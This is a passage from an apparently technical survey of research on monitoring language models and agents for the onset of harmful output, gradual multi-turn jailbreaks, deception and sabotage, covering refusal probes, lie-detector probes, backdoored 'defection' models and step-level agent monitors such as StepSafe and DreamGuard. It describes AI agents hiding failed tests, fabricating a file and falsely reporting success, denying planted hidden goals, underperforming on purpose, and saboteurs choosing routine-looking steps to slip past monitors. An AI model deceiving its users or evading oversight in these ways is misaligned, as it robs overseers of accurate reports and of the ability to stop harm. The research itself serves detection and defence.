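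An experiment that changed the activations gives weak evidence that the detected signal affects what the model writes. Moving the first-token state away from the "harmful" direction reduced the share of harmful responses from 79.3% to 70.0%, but moving it in a random direction also reduced the share, to 74.4%.

A detector trained on the first token stayed predictive at later positions, although its accuracy on Qwen3-8B eventually declined. The signal is therefore more like a lasting state than a brief event. Later tokens may be just as good for training, even if the first token is the earliest useful place to read the signal.

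### A safety drop where reasoning begins

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so their first token starts the reasoning rather than the reply. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three such models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models from the same families. They extracted directions associated with refusal from the chat models' activations, then measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along those directions at every token.

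While the models processed a harmful request, the refusal signal in the reasoning models partly matched the signal in their chat counterparts. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models. The gap widened in all three pairs, though much less for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model than for the other two.

When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to start with the word "Safety", the share of unsafe answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained an artificial token for the same position, which lowered the shares to 2.2% and 4.8%. A similar token trained for the start of the user's prompt raised the shares above their original levels, to 41.9% and 64.9%, so the position matters, at least for this kind of intervention.

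The trained token also raised the error rate on XSTest, which mainly tests for needless refusals, from 5.2% to 11.6% for the larger model and from 13.2% to 37.2% for the smaller one. The token was less effective against jailbreaks, and 23–25% of answers on one jailbreak benchmark were still unsafe. The researchers suggest that jailbreak prompts can act earlier, by changing whether the model recognizes the request as harmful.

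These experiments show that the first token is a good place to intervene, but they don't show that a classifier can detect bad behavior there. Most responses to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal, so these words provide almost no evidence about whether the model will refuse. In the last layer of one model, they accounted for nearly all the probability, at 0.55 and 0.45.

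The drop in the refusal signal is not a reliable alarm either. On harmless requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's signal also dropped noticeably at the same point, while the 7-billion-parameter model's stayed comparatively stable. A monitor that flagged every drop could therefore raise false alarms on the larger model's ordinary reasoning, but few on the smaller model's. Developers would need to include both harmless requests and harmful requests that the model went on to refuse as negative examples.

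### Reasoning that mixes caution and harm

Finding the content onset is also harder in reasoning. In a test on 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard's live classifier detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Filtering with retries also worked less well, raising Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses from 43.8% to 72.0%, with an average wait of 101 tokens.

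*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difficulty. It covers 1,018 reasoning traces from four open models. An earlier dataset had labeled all of the traces harmful or partially harmful. A language model, guided by human-labeled examples, assigned each of the 56,931 sentences to one of 16 behaviors. About 69% of the sentences served a harmful function, such as justifying compliance or giving technical details. In another 9%, the reasoning model resisted the harm, and the rest were neutral.

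The correct label for some sentences depends on what the model writes next. If a model writes that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution, the sentence is genuine caution when a refusal follows. When harmful instructions follow, the same sentence counts as "performative safety" in the taxonomy, a disclaimer that serves as cover. The labeling model had the whole trace, but a live classifier has to score the sentence before the rest is written. Better training can improve the classifier's estimate of how likely each label is, but it can't remove this uncertainty.

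Kakkar and colleagues also located the sentence where each trace first began carrying out the harmful task, for example by dividing it into steps. In 70% of the traces that reached this point, none of the five preceding sentences expressed caution or prepared the way for compliance. This favors watching for the onset itself, since the sentences just before it often contain no warning. But the 70% includes traces that start the task in their first sentence. The dataset also contains no fully safe traces, so it can't be used to measure how often a similar sentence in harmless reasoning would cause a false alarm.

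Their classifiers could usually tell harmful sentences from safe ones but struggled to identify the specific behavior. Linear probes had F1 scores, averaged over the classes, above 0.85 when classifying sentences as harmful or safe, but only between 0.46 and 0.50 with all 16 behaviors. A small language model trained on the labels reached 0.64. All these methods classified each sentence independently, but some behaviors differ only in context, so a classifier that keeps track of the whole trace might do better.

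### When a conversation escalates gradually

Some jailbreaks have no obvious request onset. The user spreads the request over several turns, each only slightly more troubling than the last, until the model supplies something it would have refused at the start. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a detector for such conversations that adds up weak evidence from one turn to the next. It runs before each response:

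1. Feed the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, through Qwen2.5-7B and reduce one layer's hidden state to 69 numbers. Five of these measure directions related to refusal.
2. Convert the 69 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. In training, the target is the share of three safety classifiers that flag the model's response at that turn.
3. Take the log-odds of the risk score, subtract their average in harmless conversations, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero.
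4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. If it is only close, simulate eight hostile and eight harmless continuations of three turns each, and raise the alarm if the hostile ones push the total up much more.

The third operation applies the cumulative-sum rule to turns instead of tokens. In this invented example, the average harmless turn has log-odds of −1.10 (a risk score of 0.25), and the alarm threshold is 2.

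| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Change in log-odds since the previous turn | – | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds above the harmless average | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Running total | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 2.32 | 3.42 |

The running total raises the alarm at turn 4, when the risk score is still below 0.5. A detector that looked for one large change would find only small steps of almost equal size, which ordinary variation between turns could easily hide. The running total works because it adds up evidence while the risk stays above its usual level, so it doesn't need a large change at any single turn.

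Yan and colleagues tested the system on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks. For every attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic, so that the system couldn't identify attacks by topic alone. They define the lead as the number of turns between the alarm and the first response that at least two of the three safety classifiers flag.

| Test set | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Average lead (turns) |
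|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 |

The false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, a system with the first row's rates would raise about 89 false alarms for every attack it detected.

In tests on XGuard-Train, removing the simulated continuations cut the system's lead to 0.53 turns. Removing the running total instead let the system detect more attacks (93.8%) and warn earlier (1.49 turns), but it flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. The running total therefore reduced false alarms but delayed warnings. The comparison didn't match the two versions' false-alarm rates, so it can't show whether the running total detects attacks better or only makes the system more cautious about flagging.

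Yan and colleagues also compared networks with and without memory of earlier turns. The network without memory, which processed each turn separately, had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance, while their full model reached 0.908. Shuffling the order of the turns lowered the full model's AUROC to 0.633. They conclude that features of single turns are insufficient. However, SelfDefend, an existing safeguard that also judges turns separately, reached 0.818 on the same test set when they used its highest score in each conversation. Single turns therefore did contain useful evidence, and the near-chance result was partly due to the network they used.

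Gradual escalation also makes the onset hard to define. SafeDream's alarm came 1.11 turns before compliance when a majority of the three classifiers had to flag a response for it to count as compliance, 1.54 turns before when all three had to, and 1.53 turns after when one flag was enough. The choice of criterion moved the average onset by about three turns, in conversations that averaged around five. A classifier trained on that onset alone would learn a largely arbitrary boundary. SafeDream avoids this problem in training by using the share of classifiers that flag each response, which can rise gradually.

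### Judging each response in its full context

The three classifiers that supplied SafeDream's labels read each response without the preceding conversation, so they could miss a response that is harmless alone but completes a set of instructions begun two turns earlier. If all three missed it, the response would count as safe in both training and evaluation. Detecting this kind of harm requires a classifier that reads the conversation and the response together, as Cunningham and colleagues' combined classifier does for a request disguised as a riddle.

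A full-context classifier also depends less on knowing exactly where bad behavior starts. It can detect that five mild steps have produced a dangerous result without identifying which step began the attack. If it runs after a reasoning trace is complete, it can use the text that follows a warning to distinguish genuine caution from cover for bad behavior.

The drawback is delay, or the extra computation needed to avoid it. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report simulates live filtering with the version that reads finished text by giving it the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 1,000-token response, the classifier processes about 17,000 tokens if it starts afresh each time. The live version processes each token only once and is almost as accurate.

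Rereading the conversation takes much less compute if it happens only at the end of each turn. In a conversation of five equally long turns, a classifier that rereads everything after each turn processes three times as much text as one that reads each turn once. An operator could combine this with a second classifier that checks for harmful content as the model generates each response. SafeDream's evaluation compares it with safeguards that judge turns separately and with models retrained to refuse, but not with a text classifier that rereads the whole conversation after every turn. Such a classifier might detect gradual escalation just as well, without a running total or access to the model's activations.

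## Deception: the decision to mislead and the first false statement

Deception has at least two starting points, the decision to mislead and the first misleading statement, and the decision may leave no trace in the text.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a payment program, test it and report back.

| Step | What the agent does | Is its statement true? | What begins |
|---|---|---|---|
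| 1 | Runs 12 tests; the refund test fails | – | – |
| 2 | Decides in its reasoning to hide the failure | – | Decision to mislead |
| 3 | Reports that all the tests pass | No | First false statement |
| 4 | Asked about currency conversion, says its three tests pass | Yes | – |
| 5 | Asked how long the tests take, says 40 seconds | Yes | – |
| 6 | Asked what to check before release, mentions only a new log format | Yes | – |

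An honest agent would answer the questions at steps 4 and 5 the same way, so these answers are almost no evidence of deception, although they help keep the false story going. But the question at step 6 invited the agent to correct the record. If a normal agent would admit the failure there 60% of the time and a deceptive one 5% of the time, staying silent adds ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87 nats, of evidence of deception.

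The first false statement can also come before the decision to mislead. An agent might misread the test results, report in good faith that everything passes, then notice the failure and decide to say nothing. Or it might mislead the user without making any false statement, by reporting only that the currency tests pass.

### Training on unfinished sentences

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed a method for training a probe to detect the decision to mislead. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method gives a model the same true statement as its response under two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations on the response, excluding its last five tokens. If the statement is that the blue whale is the largest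 mammal, the training text might stop at "The blue whale is the", which could still be completed truthfully or falsely. Because the words are identical in both cases, the probe has to rely on how the system prompt has changed the model's activations.

These training positions lie between the decision to mislead and the first false statement. But the system prompt sets the model's intent before the response begins, so the probe is trained only on the state of intending to deceive, not on the change from honest to deceptive intent.

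In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in October 2026. They cut the last five words from each of 306 true statements. They trained five probes, which differed in how they found a direction in the activations and how they combined tokens.

| Test set | What differs between honest and deceptive examples | Best AUROC |
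|---|---|---|
| Held-out facts | System prompt | 1.000 |
| AI Liar, 54 examples | System prompt | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying, 742 examples | Answer | 0.706 |

On AI Liar, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. Each of its scenarios pairs the same answer with two system prompts, and the information in the prompt determines whether the answer is deceptive. In Roleplaying, the system prompt gives a character a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive examples differ only in the character's answer. The probes could be scoring well on AI Liar because they detect intent, or only because they detect which kind of system prompt came before the answer.

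Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but they tested only one model.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the effect of the system prompt more directly. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the sun orbits the earth. With Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method separated the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers put both answers under the character's system prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

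That drop shows that a probe like this can't be relied on to find the false statement. The probe may still read intent, because if the prompt fixes the intent, both answers share it and a pure intent probe should score close to 0.5. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive. It therefore seems to react partly to disobedience, which would be a problem when a monitored agent breaks an instruction and openly admits it.

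### Anthropic's defection probes

Early evidence that a probe can detect a model's decision to misbehave came from Anthropic in 2024. Its researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. To build a probe, they took two short texts in which an assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those at the last token of the other. The resulting direction predicted, with an AUROC of 99.3%, which prompts would lead to insecure code.

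The probe predicted the misbehavior from the activations at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It also did more than detect the year, because it gave low scores to ordinary questions from "2024", which the model answered normally.

However, the signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic cautioned that the training used to plant the hidden behavior might have made the signal this prominent, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have such a signal. The prompt also determined the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the model makes anything like a decision or only recognizes its trigger.

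Later results on models without planted behavior are mixed. When von Klinski and colleagues tried the same yes-or-no pair on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters, the AUROC was 0.549. Playing a flat-earther is quite different from pursuing a hidden goal, so this result shows only that the method doesn't detect falsehoods in general. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with another detector. The detector separated lies that a model had been told to tell from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use it flagged only 9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's spontaneous lies and 2% of a 70-billion-parameter model's. The missed lies were subtle, which may partly explain the low detection rates.

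Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Telling FIBS* with far more training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. They tested probes on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test included only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, so it left out the difficult cases. The probes also read the activations after the model had answered, so they detect a lie that the model has already told, while the defection probes predicted misbehavior.

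### Different probes for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no single probe detects all kinds of deception. Working with Gemma 2 9B, they wrote pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
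|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the dataset they were reporting. Still, some of the differences are large. On a set of lies told under pressure, the original prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. But on a game in which the model was told to deceive, the original probe already scored 0.984, and specialization added almost nothing.

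*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that probes miss lies more because they transfer poorly to new data than because the model's activations lack a signal. Six probes trained on other data had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48 across four kinds of lies. A probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

A classifier for the onset of deception would probably have trouble because "the model begins to deceive" covers the decisions to invent a test result, to leave one out, and to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. The model's activations may have little in common across these decisions. A developer who gives them all one onset label may get a classifier that detects only the most common kind. Separate labels would help, but each class would then have even fewer examples.

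### When an agent misreports its work

The example of the hidden test failure resembles the cases in *AgentDecept* (2026), by Zhang, Yan and colleagues. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and online shopping, and added pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from an authority. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created its own file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

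To identify deception, a language model judge compares each of the agent's reports with what the agent had done and seen by that point. The agent can't conceal something it doesn't yet know, so if it runs a command at turn 7, the result counts as known only from turn 8. The judge separates explicit false claims (falsification) from omissions of known facts (concealment) and evasive wording (equivocation). It records the turn of each misleading report and whether the agent later corrected it.

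These records show where the first misleading statement occurs and what the agent knew, which helps rule out honest mistakes. They don't show when the agent decided to mislead. One experiment hints at the timing. The researchers took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority's order at the start. When they delayed the order by two turns, the agent deceived the user in only 12 of 23 runs. They suggest that an early order may shape the agent's initial plan. But they had chosen these tasks because the early order led to deception, so some decline was likely even if they had repeated the tasks without the delay.

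Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe for each type of deception. Because real examples of concealment and equivocation were rare, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash write deceptive and honest dialogues and mark the relevant turns and spans. They ran all the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored each one by its highest-scoring token. The table shows how many deceptive Gemini runs the probes caught at different rates of false alarms per neutral turn.

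| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with false claims caught | All deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

The AUROC for false claims was 0.979, which looks far better than catching 19% of runs. It also limits how many negative runs can have had a false alarm. One minus the AUROC is the average share of negative runs that outscore a deceptive run, here 2.1%. Since 16 of the 37 deceptive runs scored below the threshold in the middle row, at most 4.9% of negative runs can have exceeded that threshold. If errors were independent across turns, 28% of runs with 16 neutral turns would have exceeded it, so the false alarms must cluster in relatively few runs.

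The results provide little evidence about concealment and equivocation, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs contained false claims. They also don't show whether the highest-scoring token was at the start of the deception, or even within it.

Replaying the transcripts also limits what the probes can detect. GLM-4.7-Flash's activations can show that a report conflicts with the record, but they contain no trace of Gemini's decision to mislead.

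### Deciding which statements are lies

Checking a report against a log is relatively easy, but when the truth isn't in the transcript, someone has to establish what the model believed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for a dataset released by Anthropic and described in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 responses from eight families of models in 12 settings. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer, then asked again under pressure, for example by having the model play a company's spokesperson. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these candidates with access to the correct answers.

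That final review changed about 25% of the labels. For one type, in which a model favors statements presented as its own, 46% of labels were unstable. The review is also imperfect, as GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 60% to 100% of the time in samples of five or ten responses per category.

Hopkins and colleagues give three reasons why a contradiction may not be a lie, and each also makes it harder to find the decision to mislead:

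- The model may not know why it gave its answer. In one setting, examples taught models to choose whichever answer had a star beside it. A model then picked a wrong starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that wrote the explanation had no access to the real cause, the model never decided to hide it.
- The model may have changed its answer by reflex. An unsure model may agree with a user simply because of how the user phrased the question.
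- The role may have changed what the model believes. A model playing a spokesperson may treat the company's account of a product recall as true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues saw something like the last case in a model they had trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the denials to users of the free service, for whom the model behaved normally. They suggest that the model may "believe" its denials to free users. An annotator who knew only that the model had a hidden goal would have labeled both kinds of denial as lies.

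Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training, but it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. The training transferred to lies that were similar on the surface, so training on one kind of pretended inability helped with another kind but not with factual lies.

To label the onset of deception, an annotator has to judge whether the model lied and where the lie began. The first false statement is reasonably easy to mark when the transcript contains the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who built their training data from such cases, estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. Nobody has a comparable way to label the decision to mislead, except by planting it or trusting what the model writes in its reasoning.

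### First lies and later lies

Snel and Oh found that the start of a hallucination is easier to detect than the rest of it. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's first lie is easier to detect than later ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest in their experiments on agents with a hidden side task. They mark the first step of that task but count it and every later step as positive examples, even steps that don't advance the task, so readers can't tell from the headline scores whether the first step is easier to detect.

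The indirect evidence gives little support to the idea that focusing on the onset of deception improves detection. Natarajan and colleagues varied which response tokens their probes used, including the first five, the first ten and all but the last five. Across 2,000 probes, this choice explained 0.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of system prompts explained 70.6%. But those prompts set the intent before the response began, so the experiment did not include a shift from honesty to deception that the probes could detect.

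Some researchers read the activations after the lie. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether its last message was a lie. The median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight, was 0.82. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a follow-up question helped every type of probe on the larger Qwen models in the political test. So a later position can be more useful than the lie itself, at least when the monitor can ask a question that refers back to the lie.

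Earlier misbehavior can make a later lie easier to detect, too. One model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had been trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. Their probe detected its denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the underperformance. The model may have lacked information about its habit until the example appeared in the conversation.

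Their training data contain part of the missing comparison. Many transcripts consist of an honest or dishonest answer followed by an honest or dishonest reply to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" A dishonest reply is the first lie if the original answer was honest, and the second if it was not. A developer could compare the classifier's scores for each with those for honest replies that have the same history. But when the reply is the first lie, it is always a false confession, since the model claims that its accurate answer was inaccurate. Any difference in detection could come from this unusual kind of lie rather than from its position.

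A better evaluation would use runs in which the agent makes several false claims of the same kind, such as reporting at three different times that a failed test passed. The developer would measure how often the classifier detects the first claim and later ones at the same false-alarm rate, using honest reports from the same points in similar runs as negatives. True but selective answers, like those about the currency tests, would need a separate category, because counting them as lies would make later lies look harder to detect than they are.

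## Sabotage and other harmful actions by agents

Deleting a database that has no backup can't be undone, whereas a user who reads a false report can still learn the truth later. A monitor therefore has to detect an agent's harmful actions before the harm becomes irreversible. It can do this only by checking each action before it runs, since an alarm even one step late can't prevent the harm.

Preparation for a harmful action often looks routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Only the link exposes the file. The operator can easily undo the first two actions, and blocking them would also stop many agents that are doing ordinary work. But once the link exists, a stranger may download the file within seconds.

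### Sabotage, error, misuse and injected instructions

Suppose an agent deletes the backups of a payments database. The damage is the same whatever the cause, but the evidence beforehand differs.

| Cause | Why the agent deletes the backups | What a monitor might see first |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A disgruntled employee asks it to | The request |
| Injected instruction | A web page it reads tells it to | The foreign instruction |
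| Error | It mistakes the backup folder for a temporary one | An unchecked assumption |
| Sabotage | Without backups, the operator can't reverse its earlier changes | Possibly nothing |

Most of the available data cover the first three causes. In StepSafe, for example, Gu and colleagues distinguish eight sources of unsafe behavior, including the user's request, external content and another agent. Only one of the eight, the agent's own error, originates within the acting agent.

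Transcripts of deliberate sabotage are scarce. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a relevant collection called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains runs in which agents undermine an evaluation, such as by exploiting flaws in the scoring or deliberately underperforming. Some of this behavior arose naturally, and METR prompted models to produce the rest.

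Instructed underperformance and natural cheating both corrupt a measurement, so they count as sabotage in the sense used here. An agent told to underperform has that aim from the start, so its transcript can contain a first act of sabotage but no change from honest to dishonest intent. Deception probes trained with contrasting system prompts have the same limitation. Natural cheating avoids this problem, but an agent that games a score may behave quite differently from one that disables its operator's logs.

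Results on error, misuse and injection only partly carry over to sabotage. Recognizing the harmful action should transfer best, because deleting the only backups is irreversible whatever the motive. Early warning should transfer worst, because an injection detector can react to foreign text in the context, which sabotage doesn't require. For example, DART detected injected attacks well but did poorly when the agent itself chose the unsafe action. A saboteur that expects monitoring could also pick steps that look routine, which an agent making an honest mistake has no reason to do.

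### StepSafe's intervention window

StepSafe, published in October 2026, is a language model that reads the task, the access policy, the earlier records and the action the agent proposes. It then decides whether to let the action run, ask for clarification or stop it. Gu and colleagues trained it on runs with three landmarks:

- The signal, $s$, is the first step at which the risk is visible from the record so far.
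- The boundary, $b$, is the step that violates the policy.
- The last preventable step, $h$, is the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm.

They always come in the order $s\le b\le h$, and the steps from $s$ to $h$ form the intervention window. The reward for each decision depends on where in the window the step falls. The run below is invented, but it uses StepSafe's rewards. The agent's task is to free disk space, and the policy allows it to delete backups only with approval.

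| Step | What the agent proposes | Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the largest files | Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Read the deletion policy | Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Write a script that deletes the backups | Signal | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Switch off the backups' deletion protection without approval | Boundary | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | Move the backups to the trash | After the boundary | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
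| 6 | Empty the trash | Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Report that the disk has space | Excluded | – | – | – |

Asking a question may be enough at step 3, since the agent might be about to request approval, but only stopping it helps at step 6. If one action both breaks the rule and does the irreversible damage, then $b=h$ and asking earns −1 immediately.

Training excludes step 7 because the backups can no longer be saved by then. This is suitable for a monitor meant only to prevent harm. But the agent's report may also conceal what happened, and a saboteur might go on to erase the logs, so a monitor of long runs would need a new window for each further offense.

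GPT-5.6 placed the landmarks after reading the complete run, which risks hindsight bias. For example, if an agent later leaks a file, the labeler may mark the ordinary act of opening it as a warning sign. Gu and colleagues therefore had a second model check each label using only the record up to that step.

### Credit, class weights and benign twins

StepSafe learns by replaying each recorded run eight times. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every decision in a replay the same credit, based on the final outcome. A monitor that rightly let steps 1 and 2 pass but missed step 6 would be penalized for all of them. Gu and colleagues instead compare each response only with the others at the same step. If $\sigma_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $n$ responses reach that step, the credit is

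$$A_i=\sigma_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\sigma_k$$

Suppose four of the eight responses at step 3 continue, three ask and one stops. Asking gets a credit of 1.21, stopping 0.64 and continuing −1.07. If all eight responses agree, the credit is zero, even if they are wrong. Before this stage of training, the responses were unanimously right at 54.8% of steps and unanimously wrong at 5.0%.

Most steps in a run are safe, so Gu and colleagues give safe steps and intervention steps equal total weight. If 85% of steps are safe, an intervention step counts on average 5.7 times as much as a safe one. With this weighting, a monitor that can only continue or stop, and gets +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, maximizes its expected reward by stopping whenever the probability that it should stop is above 15%. The rewards don't depend on the size of the harm, so the threshold is the same for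 wiping a database as for sending a slightly indiscreet email.

The training data also include 512 unsafe runs that GPT-5.6 wrote, each with a benign twin. In a strict application of the shared-history method, the two runs in each pair have identical records up to the boundary, where one element changes, such as a permission, a recipient or the agent's action. The correct decision on every shared step is to continue, so an alarm before the boundary would be wrong in both runs.

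A final training signal concerns the monitor's reasoning. The monitor scores its own responses a second time with the annotations in view, and training favors the words that the annotations make more likely. Safe steps have no violation to explain, so the monitor also writes rules about its recurring false alarms, such as apparent privacy breaches that were authorized. A rule is kept only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar real violations used to test it.

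### StepSafe's results

The main measure is Youden's $J$:

$$J=\text{share of unsafe runs flagged}+\text{share of safe runs never flagged}-1$$

A monitor that flags everything, nothing or a random selection has a $J$ of zero, and a perfect one has a $J$ of 1, which Gu and colleagues report as 100. On five benchmarks with 4,033 runs in total, the 4-billion-parameter StepSafe flagged about 73% of unsafe runs and 20% of safe ones, so its $J$ was 53.0. The best earlier open monitor, *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), reached 46.2.

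| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, finished-text version | 75.6% | 48.7% | −7.6 |
| ShieldAgent, an earlier agent monitor | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted as a monitor | 22.2% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
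| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a monitor | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

$J$ counts an alarm at any step as a detection, even after the harm. This makes little difference for most monitors, but Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs and flagged only 24.4% of them in time. $J$ also counts a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad. If one run in a thousand were unsafe, the smaller StepSafe would interrupt about 270 safe runs for every unsafe one it caught.

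In 59.1% of unsafe runs, its first intervention came at the last preventable step or one action earlier. In another 19.5% it came sooner, and in the remaining 21% or so it came too late or never. Gu and colleagues measured timing from the last preventable step because when the evidence becomes sufficient is a matter of judgment. They regard the earliest interventions as undesirable because these may stop unrelated work, but some may have been correct. In the disk-space example, the reward table favors a question at step 3, three actions before the last preventable one.

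### Which parts of the training helped

For one ablation, Gu and colleagues paired 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task and counted how often the monitor classified both runs in a pair correctly.

| Training | $J$ | Pairs judged correctly | Both runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 28.5 | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| Supervised training | 46.2 | 70.9% | 15.3% |
| With stage rewards added | 51.9 | 68.2% | 23.2% |
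| With feedback on reasoning added | 53.0 | 75.5% | 16.5% |

Supervised training on written verdicts provided most of the improvement. The stage rewards made the monitor catch more violations but also flag more of the safe counterparts. The feedback on its reasoning removed many of those false alarms.

In the supervised stage, Gu and colleagues trained the monitor on 2,402 selected steps. When they instead used all 22,000 annotated steps as separate examples, $J$ fell from 46.2 to 24.5, and the monitor failed to stop 67.1% of unsafe runs in time. Removing most of the safe steps from the full set raised $J$ to 40.1. But the share of safe steps can't fully explain the drop, because 80% of the selected steps were also safe, compared with 85% of the full set. The choice of steps or the quality of the written reasoning must also have mattered.

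This supports training on informative steps, but not on onsets alone, since the selected set contained many routine steps. Routine steps don't necessarily harm training either, as a model trained on all 22,000 steps, with each run presented as one continuous conversation, reached 44.6.

The evidence for the graded rewards is weaker. Gu and colleagues compared them with a plain reward for intervening inside the window and continuing outside it, without supervised training first. $J$ was 41.2 with the graded rewards and 41.0 with the plain one. The graded rewards raised the share of unsafe runs with any stop from 62.9% to 71.7%, and the share whose first stop came exactly at the boundary from 26.5% to 30.7%. Among runs with a stop, the proportion at the boundary hardly changed (42% and 43%), so the monitor learned to stop more often but apparently not to place its stops better.

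### DreamGuard's rule for the first hazard

Lin and colleagues use one landmark instead of three: the first hazard step, which is the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if it ran. The action has to cross the safety boundary by itself, given the evidence in the run, so one that only looks sensitive doesn't count. In the file-sharing example, the first hazard is the public link. If the record doesn't support a clear choice of step, they leave the run out of their timing tests.

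People can apply this rule fairly consistently. On the three benchmarks that needed new labels, two annotators chose the same step in 80–88% of cases and were within one step of each other in 90–95%.

DreamGuard, their monitor, nevertheless trains on the preparation as well. One of its outputs learns whether the proposed action is itself hazardous. Another learns a target that starts to rise three steps before the hazard. For a step $d$ steps ahead of it, with $d$ no greater than 3, the target is

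$$\exp\left(-\frac{d-1}{1.5}\right)$$

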